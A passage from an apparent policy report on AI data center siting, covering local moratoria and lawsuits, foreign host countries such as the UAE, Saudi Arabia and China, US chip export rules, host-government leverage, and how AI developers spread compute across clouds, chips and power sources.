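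BloombergNEF estimated that the delay could cost the nearly 50 GW of exposed projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is about $300 million per gigawatt, or 1% of the $30 billion it typically costs to build and equip a gigawatt of capacity. Within a week, operators including Skybox and Mara had publicly committed to the governor's standards (Patel, 2026, *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*). Companies that wanted to connect in Texas evidently preferred to cooperate rather than leave.

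The most widely quoted count of disrupted projects comes from Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI research firm 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the number of opposition groups grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later.

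The $130 billion is a poor measure of what opponents stopped. The public summary adds blocked and delayed projects together, so a $10 billion campus adds $10 billion to the total whether it is delayed a month or never opens. The summary also doesn't explain how the tracker separates delays caused by opposition from those caused by a shortage of power or money. Some news reports dropped the distinction between blocked and delayed projects, as in The Next Web's headline *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*.

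*$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, an earlier Data Center Watch summary, separately listed $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed over two years. If the blocked share was also 28% in early 2026, opponents blocked about $37 billion of projects. At $20–30 billion per gigawatt, that is 1.2–1.8 GW, compared with the 14–21 GW that forecasters expected the country to add during the year. The blocked capacity could be higher, because announced project values often leave out the chips.

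### The lawsuits

Developers have challenged moratoria in court, and their case is strongest when the local government lacked the power to pause construction. Texas counties, unlike cities, generally can't zone land. When Hill County adopted the state's first county moratorium in May 2026, a developer sued for $100 million. The county withdrew the moratorium two weeks after adopting it, and the developer dropped the suit in exchange for $100,000 in legal fees, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*.

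The state's attorney in Logan County, Illinois, declared the county's 12-month data center moratorium invalid without a court ruling, which cleared the way for a vote on a $5 billion project (Olsen, *Data center moratorium declared invalid*, 2026). In Minnesota, a data center owner argues that the city of Eagan also lacked authority to impose its one-year pause (MPR News, *Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium*, 2026).

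Developers also have a fairly strong case, called a vested rights claim, when they received a permit and spent money before the rules changed. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80% of voters approved a ban on data centers above 25 MW. The real estate company Prologis was already building a 250 MW data center there with the city's approval, and it sued nine days after the vote. In North Carolina, a developer says it had spent more than $11 million on a 750 MW project before Chatham County's moratorium.

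The claim that moratoria are unconstitutional is harder to win. Heatmap News' *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim* (2026) describes federal suits against Nashville; Wixom, Michigan; and Urbana, Ohio. In Nashville, the developer DC Blox argued that the city had singled it out and denied it due process. But courts usually uphold a land-use rule if the government had a rational reason for it, and in 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month moratorium near Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation.

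Early court challenges to data center moratoriums have had mixed results. A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed one developer's suit but left the developer free to file again (Law360, *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*). A judge in California doubted Imperial County's reasons for a freeze that blocked what would be the state's largest data center (Trellis, *California Judge Skeptical of County's Data Center Freeze*).

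A developer's lawsuit against a local government can be effective even if the legal case is weak. Daniel Metzger of Columbia Law School told Heatmap News that a suit is fairly cheap for the developer to file but costly for the government to defend against. A $100 million claim could exceed a small county's annual budget, so the county's board may give in before a judge rules. Cities with clear zoning powers and good lawyers can hold out longer.

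### Federal attempts to speed approval

On July 23, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to offer federal land and speed up permits for data centers that add more than 100 MW of load for AI. The next day, the Energy Department chose four of its own sites in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. County zoning usually doesn't apply on federal land, so a project there can avoid the local boards that have been refusing permits.

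The order does much less for a data center on private land, where most companies build. Faster federal review helps only if a project needs a federal permit, and many need none. Even a site on federal land needs power and equipment, and the state may still regulate its electricity supply. The federal government has more influence through FERC's proceeding on grid connections, though FERC has been careful not to take over the states' authority.

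A second order, in December 2025, told officials to propose a national law that would replace many state AI laws. The proposal was to leave states' authority over data center infrastructure intact, apart from general permitting reforms.

### Ireland, Singapore, the Netherlands and Malaysia

Ireland has restricted grid connections for data centers, which consumed 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024. In 2021 the national energy regulator told grid companies to favor data centers that were outside congested areas, brought their own generation or could reduce their electricity use. EirGrid, the grid operator, in effect stopped offering new connections around Dublin until 2028.

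The regulator replaced this near-ban on new connections in December 2025. A new data center must now provide generation or storage that matches the capacity it requests, on site or nearby, and make it available to the electricity market. Within about six years, it must also get the equivalent of 80% of its annual use from new renewable projects in Ireland. A data center using a constant 100 MW would need around 270 MW of wind turbines to meet the 80% requirement, if the turbines average 30% of their rated output.

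Singapore has little land and imports almost all of its fuel. It stopped approving new data centers in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with a competition judged partly on energy efficiency and each project's economic benefits. A year later it gave four operators about 80 MW in total, around 6% of the data center capacity the country already had. A second round, opened in December 2025, offered at least 200 MW and required applicants to get half of their power from approved low-carbon sources. Singapore can set demanding terms because companies want to be close to its finance industry and its undersea cables.

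Much of the demand that Singapore turned away went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Johor had almost no data centers in 2021 and became one of Southeast Asia's largest markets within a few years. It then became selective too, and in 2024 its officials said they had rejected nearly 30% of applications, mainly over concerns about power and water.

The Netherlands has mostly refused projects rather than asking for something in return for approval. After protests against a Meta data center planned in Zeewolde, the government paused very large projects in 2022, and Meta abandoned the site. Since 2024, national rules have allowed new data centers of more than 10 hectares and 70 MW only in parts of two northern municipalities. Smaller ones can still wait a long time for a connection because the grid is full in much of the country. The regulator lets grid companies give priority to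 projects that relieve congestion and to uses such as hospitals, schools and housing, but not to ordinary data centers.

### What governments have asked for in return

Governments have mostly asked data center companies to cover the costs they impose on others. Ireland wants new generating capacity from them. Texas requires data centers to pay for the transmission lines built to serve them and to help lower household bills, according to *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). Ohio's large-load tariff has a similar aim. Local governments often want jobs or tax revenue, and some Gulf states also negotiate for computing that their own people and companies can use.

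The Texas audit is good evidence of what a powerful host government wants to know about data centers. It covers each project's subsidies, power supply, water use, effects on neighbors and ownership, but not what models will run there or whether anyone has tested them. The ownership question comes closest to AI policy, because the state's regulators also want a law to stop foreign actors from using large data centers to threaten the grid, though that proposal concerns grid safety rather than AI itself.

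One American policy did tie a site's approval to how companies develop AI. In January 2025 President Biden offered federal land for large AI data centers. Companies that leased it would have had to protect their models from theft and help the government assess the national security risks of models developed there. Trump's July order revoked the policy before any company had signed a lease, so nobody knows whether companies would have accepted the terms.

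In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that some local governments in China were offering to cut power bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips, but not for those that used Nvidia's. The condition influences which chips developers use but not what their models do. A data center that refuses it loses the subsidy but can still buy power at the normal price.

In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers, partly to give democratic institutions time to catch up with AI. Most local moratoria have a narrower purpose. Residents usually object to noise, water use or higher bills, and a company can address many of these objections without changing its models.

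### Whether approval could be used to govern AI

Approval is an attractive way to regulate AI because a large data center is hard to hide and its owner needs permission before spending most of the money. If a company expects to make $5 billion a year from a gigawatt, a six-month delay would cost it $2.5 billion, so a government that can delay it that long could in principle impose conditions costing up to that amount. Independent safety tests, or regular reports on what a site's chips are doing, would cost far less. The quick response of companies in Texas suggests that they accept cheap conditions when they want to build in a particular place.

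The usual argument against governments having much leverage is that companies can move their projects. Johor's growth and xAI's decision to put its power plant across a state border support this. Nearly half of the data centers planned in Texas are in unincorporated areas, compared with 12% of existing ones, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Cities can't zone that land, and counties generally can't block the projects. If a company has a second site ready, being refused the first causes little delay, so the government can only impose conditions that cost the company no more than moving would.

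Moving a project elsewhere is becoming harder as more places restrict data centers. If a company can't build in Loudoun County, its second and third choices may have moratoria too. But one county may want less noise while a state wants cheaper electricity, so they aren't making a common demand about AI. If each gets what it asked for, the pressure ends without any change to the developer's models.

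Inference creates another problem for a government that controls only one site. Suppose a state lets a data center open only if its operator agrees not to run models that have failed a safety test. The developer can run those models in another state and serve the same customers over the internet, with a delay few of them would notice. To prevent this, the condition would have to cover everything the developer does, and a company would resist that much more strongly than a condition on one site.

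American local governments would probably also lack the legal authority to require AI testing as a condition of a permit. States give them power over land use, and the Supreme Court requires that any land or money they demand in exchange for a permit be related and roughly proportional to the project's effects. A county can justify noise limits by pointing to a data center's fans, but it would struggle to connect chatbot testing to the data center's effects on its neighbors. State utility commissions face a similar limit because the laws that give them authority concern prices and reliability.

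A national government could avoid most of these problems by passing a law that covers every large data center in the country. A developer that refused the law's conditions would have to move abroad, which takes longer and exposes it to another government's demands. The United States is in the best position to try this because it hosts most of the largest AI data centers. Since July 2025, however, it has used its control over federal sites to speed construction and has dropped the only approval conditions that dealt with the models themselves.

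## Energy-rich countries as hosts for AI

Several countries have offered to host data centers that American companies struggle to power at home. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have made some of the largest offers. China adds more electricity each year than any other country. But a country also needs advanced chips, and the United States controls most of the chip supply through export licenses.

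### What a host country can offer and what it lacks

A host country can offer spare power, quick approval and money. The UAE can offer quick approval because the people behind its main AI project also help run the state. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, the company leading the project, is the national security adviser and the president's brother.

The UAE lacks leading chips and models of its own, and it has few customers at home. Suppose each of its roughly 11 million residents gave an AI agent ten tasks a day, at 150 Wh per task. The average power would be

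11 million × 10 × 150 Wh ÷ 24 hours ≈ 690 MW.

The UAE plans 5 GW of data centers, so it would have to sell most of their output abroad or use them for training.

Oil-rich countries also do not necessarily have spare electricity. At full capacity, the UAE's planned 5 GW of data centers could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The same load would be about 1% of the electricity American customers buy. The UAE therefore has to build power plants for AI too. One project there combines 5.2 GW of solar panels with 19,000 megawatt-hours of batteries to supply a constant 1 GW, for about $6 billion.

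### The UAE agreement and its export licenses

President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled a data center campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5 GW campus, starting with a 1 GW data center. G42 is building this first data center, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank, at a cost of about $30 billion.

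The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centers in the United States in return for American chips, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The preliminary terms reported in 2025 would have let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. At 3,000 watts per chip, a year's imports would need 1.5 GW, so filling the whole campus would take more than three years.

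American law can restrict the sale of a chip made in Taiwan, because its design and manufacture depend on American technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved only 35,000 advanced chips for G42, enough for about 105 MW. It relaxed the terms in July 2026 with a rule set out in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026):

| Recipient in the UAE | Terms for advanced AI chips |
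|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the military | No license requirement, but state-owned companies and contractors don't qualify |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No license requirement |
| G42 and the related company Core42 | No license requirement until April 6, 2027 |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | License required, but the department intends to review applications favorably |
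| Other companies | License required, unless the department adds them to the approved list |

G42 and Core42 have to become American companies by April 6, 2027, or apply to keep their approval. In September G42 was in early talks about bringing in American majority owners or setting up a new company in the United States, but had not made a decision, according to Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026). The UAE's leading AI company was considering giving up control to keep buying chips, which is strong evidence that the United States has more leverage in this relationship.

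### What the Iran war changed

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times. The strikes destroyed little AI capacity because these were ordinary cloud data centers, but the damage showed that Iran could hit data centers in the Gulf.

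In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and included a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that air defenses can protect data centers. By May 6, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, of which 150 missiles (about 7%) and 253 drones (about 5%) hit something. But a very valuable target is less safe, because an attacker could send many drones at it. If each drone has a 5% chance of getting through, an attack with 20 drones has a 64% chance of at least one hit, and an attack with 50 has a 92% chance. A single drone would probably damage only part of one building, so spreading the chips over many buildings limits the loss.

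The UAE appears to have reached a similar conclusion. Four people told Reuters that the 5 GW campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were considering air defenses, underground buildings and, for military data, sites inside mountains. Splitting the campus suits inference but makes the largest training runs harder. G42 said the work was progressing as planned.

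The war also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Epoch AI reported that shipping had not meaningfully resumed as of April 9, the day after a ceasefire agreement. The closure made heavy equipment harder to import and reduced the oil income that pays for the projects. It didn't directly cut off fuel for Gulf power plants, which can burn gas that arrives by pipeline.

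The closure blocked about 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by around 70%. American prices stayed stable because the country's export terminals were already full, so foreign buyers couldn't bid for more of its gas. The war therefore made the United States a more attractive host than countries that import their gas.

By December 8, 2026, the first phase of the UAE campus had two completed buildings designed for a total of 200 MW, according to Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*. That is 4% of the planned 5 GW and about a fifth of the capacity of Amazon's site in Indiana. The buildings took 19 months from the campus's announcement, close to the usual time for building a large data center, though completed buildings may still lack chips.

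### Saudi Arabia's plans

The Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, owns 51% of Humain, the country's AI company, and the oil company Saudi Aramco owns the other 49%. In May, Soliman gave Humain's 2030 target as 1.9 GW. By November the target was 3 GW, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The Saudi newspaper *Al-Eqtisadiah* (2026) reported plans for more than 6 GW in total.

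The deals it has signed are much smaller. In October, Humain agreed to add 84 MW of Nvidia computing, including 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The cloud company Nebius became the first customer for a planned campus at Neom, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Humain already serves some customers with AMD's chips, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

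Chip licenses are one reason to doubt the larger targets. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 advanced chips for Humain, the same number as for G42. The July 2026 exemptions cover only the UAE.

Two loans Humain signed in November 2026 show how the costs of chips and power compare. One provides up to $293 million for chips that need about 25 MW. The other provides up to $373 million for substations, lines and grid connections for as much as 1 GW. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) argues from the larger grid loan that grid connections will become the bottleneck and that whoever controls them will set the terms.

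The loans give only weak support to that conclusion. The grid loan is larger because it covers 40 times as much capacity:

| | Loan | Capacity | Loan per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $293 million | 25 MW | $11.7 million |
| Grid connections | $373 million | 1,000 MW | $0.37 million |

Filling the full gigawatt with chips at the first loan's rate per megawatt would cost $11.7 billion, about 31 times the grid loan. It makes sense to build the grid early because it takes longer. The chips will also require American permission.

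### How much AI the Gulf could host

Even leaving the war aside, Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever host more than about 10% of the world's AI data centers. The Gulf states produce only about 2% of the world's economic output, and their workforces and total electricity generation are small compared with those of the United States, Europe or the rest of Asia. Epoch AI cites Amelia Michael, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, who found that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States. The UAE's environment and small local workforce are further obstacles.

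Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington, is more optimistic. He argues that the war has not changed the Gulf's three main advantages, which are long-term state investment, cheap energy and a location close to South Asia and East Africa. The institute has received funding from the UAE, which is a reason to check his claims against other evidence.

He and Michael disagree about energy costs. This may be because gas is cheap to produce in the Gulf, but a gas plant there burns fuel that could earn more as an export. The UAE also imports some of its gas from Qatar. But electricity is a small part of an AI data center's costs, so cheap power is a much weaker reason to build in the Gulf than an early start.

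The Gulf's location is also a weak argument for running most inference there. Soliman estimates a round trip of 25–40 milliseconds between the Gulf and South Asia, compared with 150–200 from the American East Coast. Most people using chatbots or agents would barely notice the difference. Lower latency matters more for live speech, but a data center in Mumbai would be even closer to Indian users.

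The two forecasts are closer than they seem. Soliman counts 8–10 GW of planned capacity in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. If the world had 100 GW of AI data centers by the time those projects opened, the Gulf would host 8–10% of the total, within Epoch AI's limit. The Gulf would exceed that limit only if its projects grew faster than those elsewhere, and by late 2026 most of them had barely begun.

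### Gulf money and Gulf electricity

Gulf governments can invest in AI without hosting data centers. The sovereign wealth funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar hold more than $5 trillion, and the UAE is already paying for data centers in the United States. Epoch AI suggests that some companies plan data centers in the Gulf partly to win over these investors. If so, electricity alone would not have attracted those data centers to the region.

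The American export rule supports this reading. The stated reasons for treating the UAE favorably are military cooperation, trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and they don't include spare electricity. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the rule's favorable treatment of the Emirati firm MGX and called for the commerce secretary to testify. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The timing alone does not show that the investment influenced the rule.

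Gulf money has also influenced which investors a leading AI developer is willing to accept. In a leaked 2025 memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" of capital. He decided to seek some of it despite moral reservations about enriching "dictators". The decision did not concern how Anthropic built its models.

Developers can also get money elsewhere. The largest cloud companies pay for their data centers mostly from their own profits and borrowing, although Soliman writes that no other class of investor is paying $30–50 billion for a single gigawatt. Epoch AI puts Gulf investment in AI at tens of billions of dollars a year, which would be a few percent of an industry total of $1 trillion. Anthropic raised about $81 billion by listing on the stock market in November (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026),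 so it now depends less on any one group of investors.

The war threatened the Gulf states' investment money more than their power supply. Before the war, about 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz. In April, Saudi Arabia and the UAE exported more than 5 million barrels a day through pipelines that avoid the strait. Higher prices would have replaced some of the lost income, but a long closure would leave Gulf funds with less to invest at home or abroad.

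### China has the power but not enough chips

China used about 10,400 TWh of electricity in 2025, roughly two and a half times as much as the United States. It added about 540 GW of rated generating capacity that year, compared with about 53 GW in the United States. Most of the new Chinese capacity was solar and wind, so the difference in reliable supply is smaller than the difference in rated capacity. Growth in consumption is a better measure of added supply. China used about 500 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, equivalent to a constant 57 GW, which is almost twice the 30 GW that all the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025.

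China's chip industry is far behind. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated in December 2025 that the AI chips made in 2026 by Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would have only about 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. American export controls make the shortage hard to fix because they keep advanced manufacturing equipment out of China.

Abundant power can make up for inefficient chips. In 2025 SemiAnalysis compared a Huawei system with an Nvidia one:

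| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Computing (16-bit operations per second) | 300 quadrillion | 180 quadrillion |

The Huawei system does 1.7 times as much computing with 3.9 times the power, so each unit of computing takes 2.3 times as much electricity. Matching a 1 GW American data center would require about 2.3 GW, and China could easily supply the extra 1.3 GW.

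It would also require 3.2 times as many chips, or about 1.07 million Huawei chips in place of 333,000 from Nvidia. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of this model in 2026. Huawei also has newer chips, but electricity can't make up for chips that a country's factories can't make. Spare power lets China use more of the chips it has, including old and inefficient ones.

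China can also import some chips. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing license applications for Nvidia's H200, an improved H100, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The rule in the Federal Register sets conditions that are hardest to meet when chips are scarce. Exporters must certify that the United States has enough H200s and that making more for China will not take factory capacity from American customers.

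Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries as well. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts this, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

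12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips,

which would draw only about 1.3 MW. A foreign host with plenty of power therefore can't sell much computing to Chinese companies without American approval, if it uses American chips.

### Limits in Malaysia, Norway and Canada

Malaysia became a major host by taking projects that Singapore turned away, then grew more selective as power and water became scarce. The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that companies will divert them to China. American companies and their subsidiaries can qualify for an exemption. Microsoft could therefore find it easier than a Malaysian company to get chips for a data center in Johor.

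Norway gets almost all its electricity from hydropower and wind, but parts of its northern grid have little spare capacity for large new customers. In June 2025 the government said it would temporarily ban new data centers that mine cryptocurrency with the most power-intensive methods, to save electricity for other uses.

Canada also has cheap hydropower and gas, and its provinces have started to ration connections. Alberta's grid operator limited new large connections to 1,200 MW through 2028 after companies asked for more than 16,000 MW. British Columbia decided to hold a competition every two years for 300 MW for AI projects and 100 MW for other data centers. These limits make an approved site more valuable but keep each province's share of the world's AI small.

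### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon described in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) how a host country can gain leverage over a foreign investor. Before a company builds a mine, it can go to another country, so the host offers low taxes and other favorable terms. Once the company has built the mine, it can't move it. The host can then raise taxes, demand part ownership or take over the mine completely. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, because the original terms no longer match each side's bargaining power.

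Saudi Arabia's oil industry followed this pattern. American companies developed the fields, and the government bought 25% of Aramco in 1973, raised its stake to 60% by 1974 and owned all of it by 1980. By then the wells and pipelines were in place, and the country could hire people to run them.

A data center's building and power plant, like a mine, last for decades and can't be moved. But whenever the chips need replacing, their owner can put the new ones somewhere else. Suppose an American company puts $20 billion of chips in a Gulf data center and writes off their cost evenly over five years. It has $20 billion at stake when the site opens, $8 billion after three years and nothing after five. Its stake falls more slowly when chips are scarce and old ones keep their value, as they did in 2026.

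Gulf financing weakens the host's position further. According to Soliman, Gulf governments provide the capital in many of these projects to reduce the risk to American cloud companies. A host that pays for the buildings and power plants has the most to lose if the American companies leave, so by Vernon's argument it loses bargaining power.

The host also needs a steady supply of foreign technology. If a country kept its old chips but could not buy new ones, a competitor with the same amount of electricity could do 2.7 times as much computing after three years and 5.4 times as much after five, assuming efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year. In a 1987 study of American manufacturers abroad, the political scientist Stephen Kobrin similarly found that hosts did not steadily gain leverage in industries where the technology kept changing.

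G42's possible sale to American owners would be nearly the opposite of what happened to Aramco, whose American owners were bought out by Saudi Arabia. The UAE had also given up its best alternative supplier by promising to cut its AI ties with China. The balance of leverage could shift if Chinese chips became competitive, American licenses became permanent, or chips stopped improving so quickly.

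### Seizure and coercion

A government can take over a data center even if it can't keep the equipment up to date. In 2022, Western sanctions required leasing companies to take back their aircraft from Russia, but Russia kept more than 400 of them, worth about $10 billion. Russian airlines kept many flying with parts taken from other planes or imported indirectly. Russia's dependence on foreign parts made the seizure costly but did not prevent it.

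Seized chips could also keep working for years. 200 MW can power about 67,000 chips at 3,000 watts each, and these would rent for up to $3.5 billion a year at the October 2026 price for a B200. The developer could withhold its own models, but the new operator could run models whose weights anyone can download. For the UAE, the main loss would be the chips it could no longer buy for the other 4.8 GW. This gives it a strong reason to cooperate, though that reason will weaken once it finishes expanding.

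Democracies sometimes take control of foreign technology companies too. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving itself power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker based in the Netherlands. China controlled a later step in production and responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. This left carmakers short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

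A host government can also apply pressure without seizing anything, by interrupting the power, demanding customers' data or threatening local staff. At OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $10 billion per gigawatt, losing 200 MW would cost it up to $5.5 million a day if it had no spare capacity elsewhere. That is about a tenth of its revenue at the time, which would be a serious loss but far from enough to put it out of business.

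Theft of model weights is harder to contain. To run inference at a site, a developer usually has to store the model's weights there, and a government that controls the building may be able to copy them. Encryption and careful monitoring make copying more difficult. If the government succeeded, canceling its chip licenses would limit how widely it could use the model but would not get the weights back.

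## How developers limit their dependence on hosts

If a landlord or government shuts a data center, the developer still has its model, so the shutdown does little harm if the developer can run the model somewhere else. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore rented from competing clouds, used several kinds of chips and invested in power plants since 2025.

### Moving inference to another site

A model is easy to move. One with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in 80 seconds. Large developers usually keep copies at several sites already, so they mainly have to redirect customers' requests.

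The chips and their power supply can't move nearly as fast, so the other sites need spare capacity for the extra work. Suppose a developer loses one of five sites, each able to do 100 units of work.

| | Sites 70% busy | Sites 95% busy |
|---|---|---|
| Work before the loss | 350 units | 475 units |
| Capacity of the other four sites | 400 units | 400 units |
| Result | All the work fits, and the sites are 87.5% busy | 75 units, or 16% of the work, have nowhere to run |

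With five equal-sized sites, the developer can lose one without dropping any work only if it uses no more than 80% of its total capacity. With ten, the limit is 90%, so a developer with many small sites needs less spare capacity than one with a few large sites.

Spare capacity is expensive when computing is scarce. If each of the five sites has 1 GW of B200 chips, running them at 80% instead of 95% leaves another 0.75 GW idle. At the October 2026 rental price, those chips could bring in $13 billion a year. Anthropic probably keeps little in reserve, because its prospectus says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*.

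A developer can use its research computing as a cheaper reserve. Suppose the developer in the 95% case divides its computing evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI did in 2025. With four sites remaining, it can still supply the 237.5 units its customers need by cutting research from 237.5 units to 162.5. Its customers may notice nothing, and a host that hoped to cause an outage would only delay the developer's next model by taking away about a third of its research computing. This works if the research chips can also serve customers and the developer has software ready to switch them over.

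Laws and contracts can also prevent developers from moving inference. If a European hospital requires its data to stay in the European Union, a developer cannot process that data on spare chips in Texas. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft originally gave Microsoft's cloud exclusive rights to host the programming interface that other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models.

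### Spreading work across clouds and chips

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic now each have several large suppliers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compiled many of their deals from filings, announcements and news reports. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reported one of the latest. The table shows some of the main arrangements.

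| Developer | Supplier | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Oracle | About $300 billion | 2025 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | October 2025 |
| OpenAI | SB Energy, in Ohio | About 8 GW of IT power for 20 years | August 2026 |
| OpenAI | TensorWave | 457 MW of AMD chips over six years | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $30 billion for about 1 GW | November 2025 |
| Anthropic | Amazon | More than $100 billion for up to 5 GW | April 2026 |
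| Anthropic | Google | $121.3 billion | Total as of November 2026 |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 | May to October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Lambda and Nscale | At least 460 MW over six years | August 2026 |

Much of this capacity doesn't exist yet, so it can't take over work if a running site fails. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced in April that the company had secured more than 10 GW in the United States. That month, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found 0.6 GW running at Abilene, the most advanced of the seven American sites in OpenAI's Stargate program. It projected more than 9 GW across all seven by 2029.

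OpenAI and Anthropic also each rely on two companies for about three-quarters of their contracted supply. By AIStockWire's count, Oracle and Microsoft account for $550 billion of OpenAI's $730 billion in contracts. According to a tally by The Information that Parekh cites, Anthropic had signed for at least 14.8 GW since October 2025, including 11 GW from Amazon and Google. If all 14.8 GW were running and Amazon withdrew its 5 GW, the other suppliers could take over the work only if Anthropic had been using less than two-thirds of its capacity.

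Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips, designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic says this makes its service more resilient. It also lets the company lease a building before deciding which chips to put there. But TSMC manufactures the advanced processors in all four families, so the variety protects Anthropic much better from a dispute with Nvidia than from a disruption in Taiwan.

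### Owning power plants or signing contracts for their output

In December 2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed to buy the energy developer Intersect Power for $4.75 billion in cash and take on its debt. Intersect builds power plants beside data centers and expected to have 10.8 GW of projects operating or in development by 2028. The deal left some of Intersect's existing plants with other investors, so Alphabet was mainly buying future projects and a team that could build them.

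Large technology companies more often sign long contracts with plant owners. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for 20 years, which gave the owner, Constellation, a reason to restart it. But the reactor will supply the PJM grid, not Microsoft's data centers directly, so the contract wouldn't stop PJM or a local utility from cutting a data center's power in a shortage.

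Amazon tried to get power more directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant, also in Pennsylvania. In November 2024 FERC rejected a plan to send more power straight from the plant to Amazon's data center next door. In 2025 Amazon and the plant's owner, Talen, agreed that Talen would deliver up to 1,920 MW through the grid instead.

Owning a power plant gives a developer more control over decisions that a contract doesn't cover. An owner can send scarce turbines to a different campus or change the order in which it builds plants, while a customer would have to renegotiate. A contract leaves more of the construction risk with the supplier and can entitle the customer to compensation for delays. Neither arrangement can replace a missing transmission line or override an emergency order from the grid operator. A plant's physical connection to the data center matters more for protection against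 power cuts than who owns the plant.

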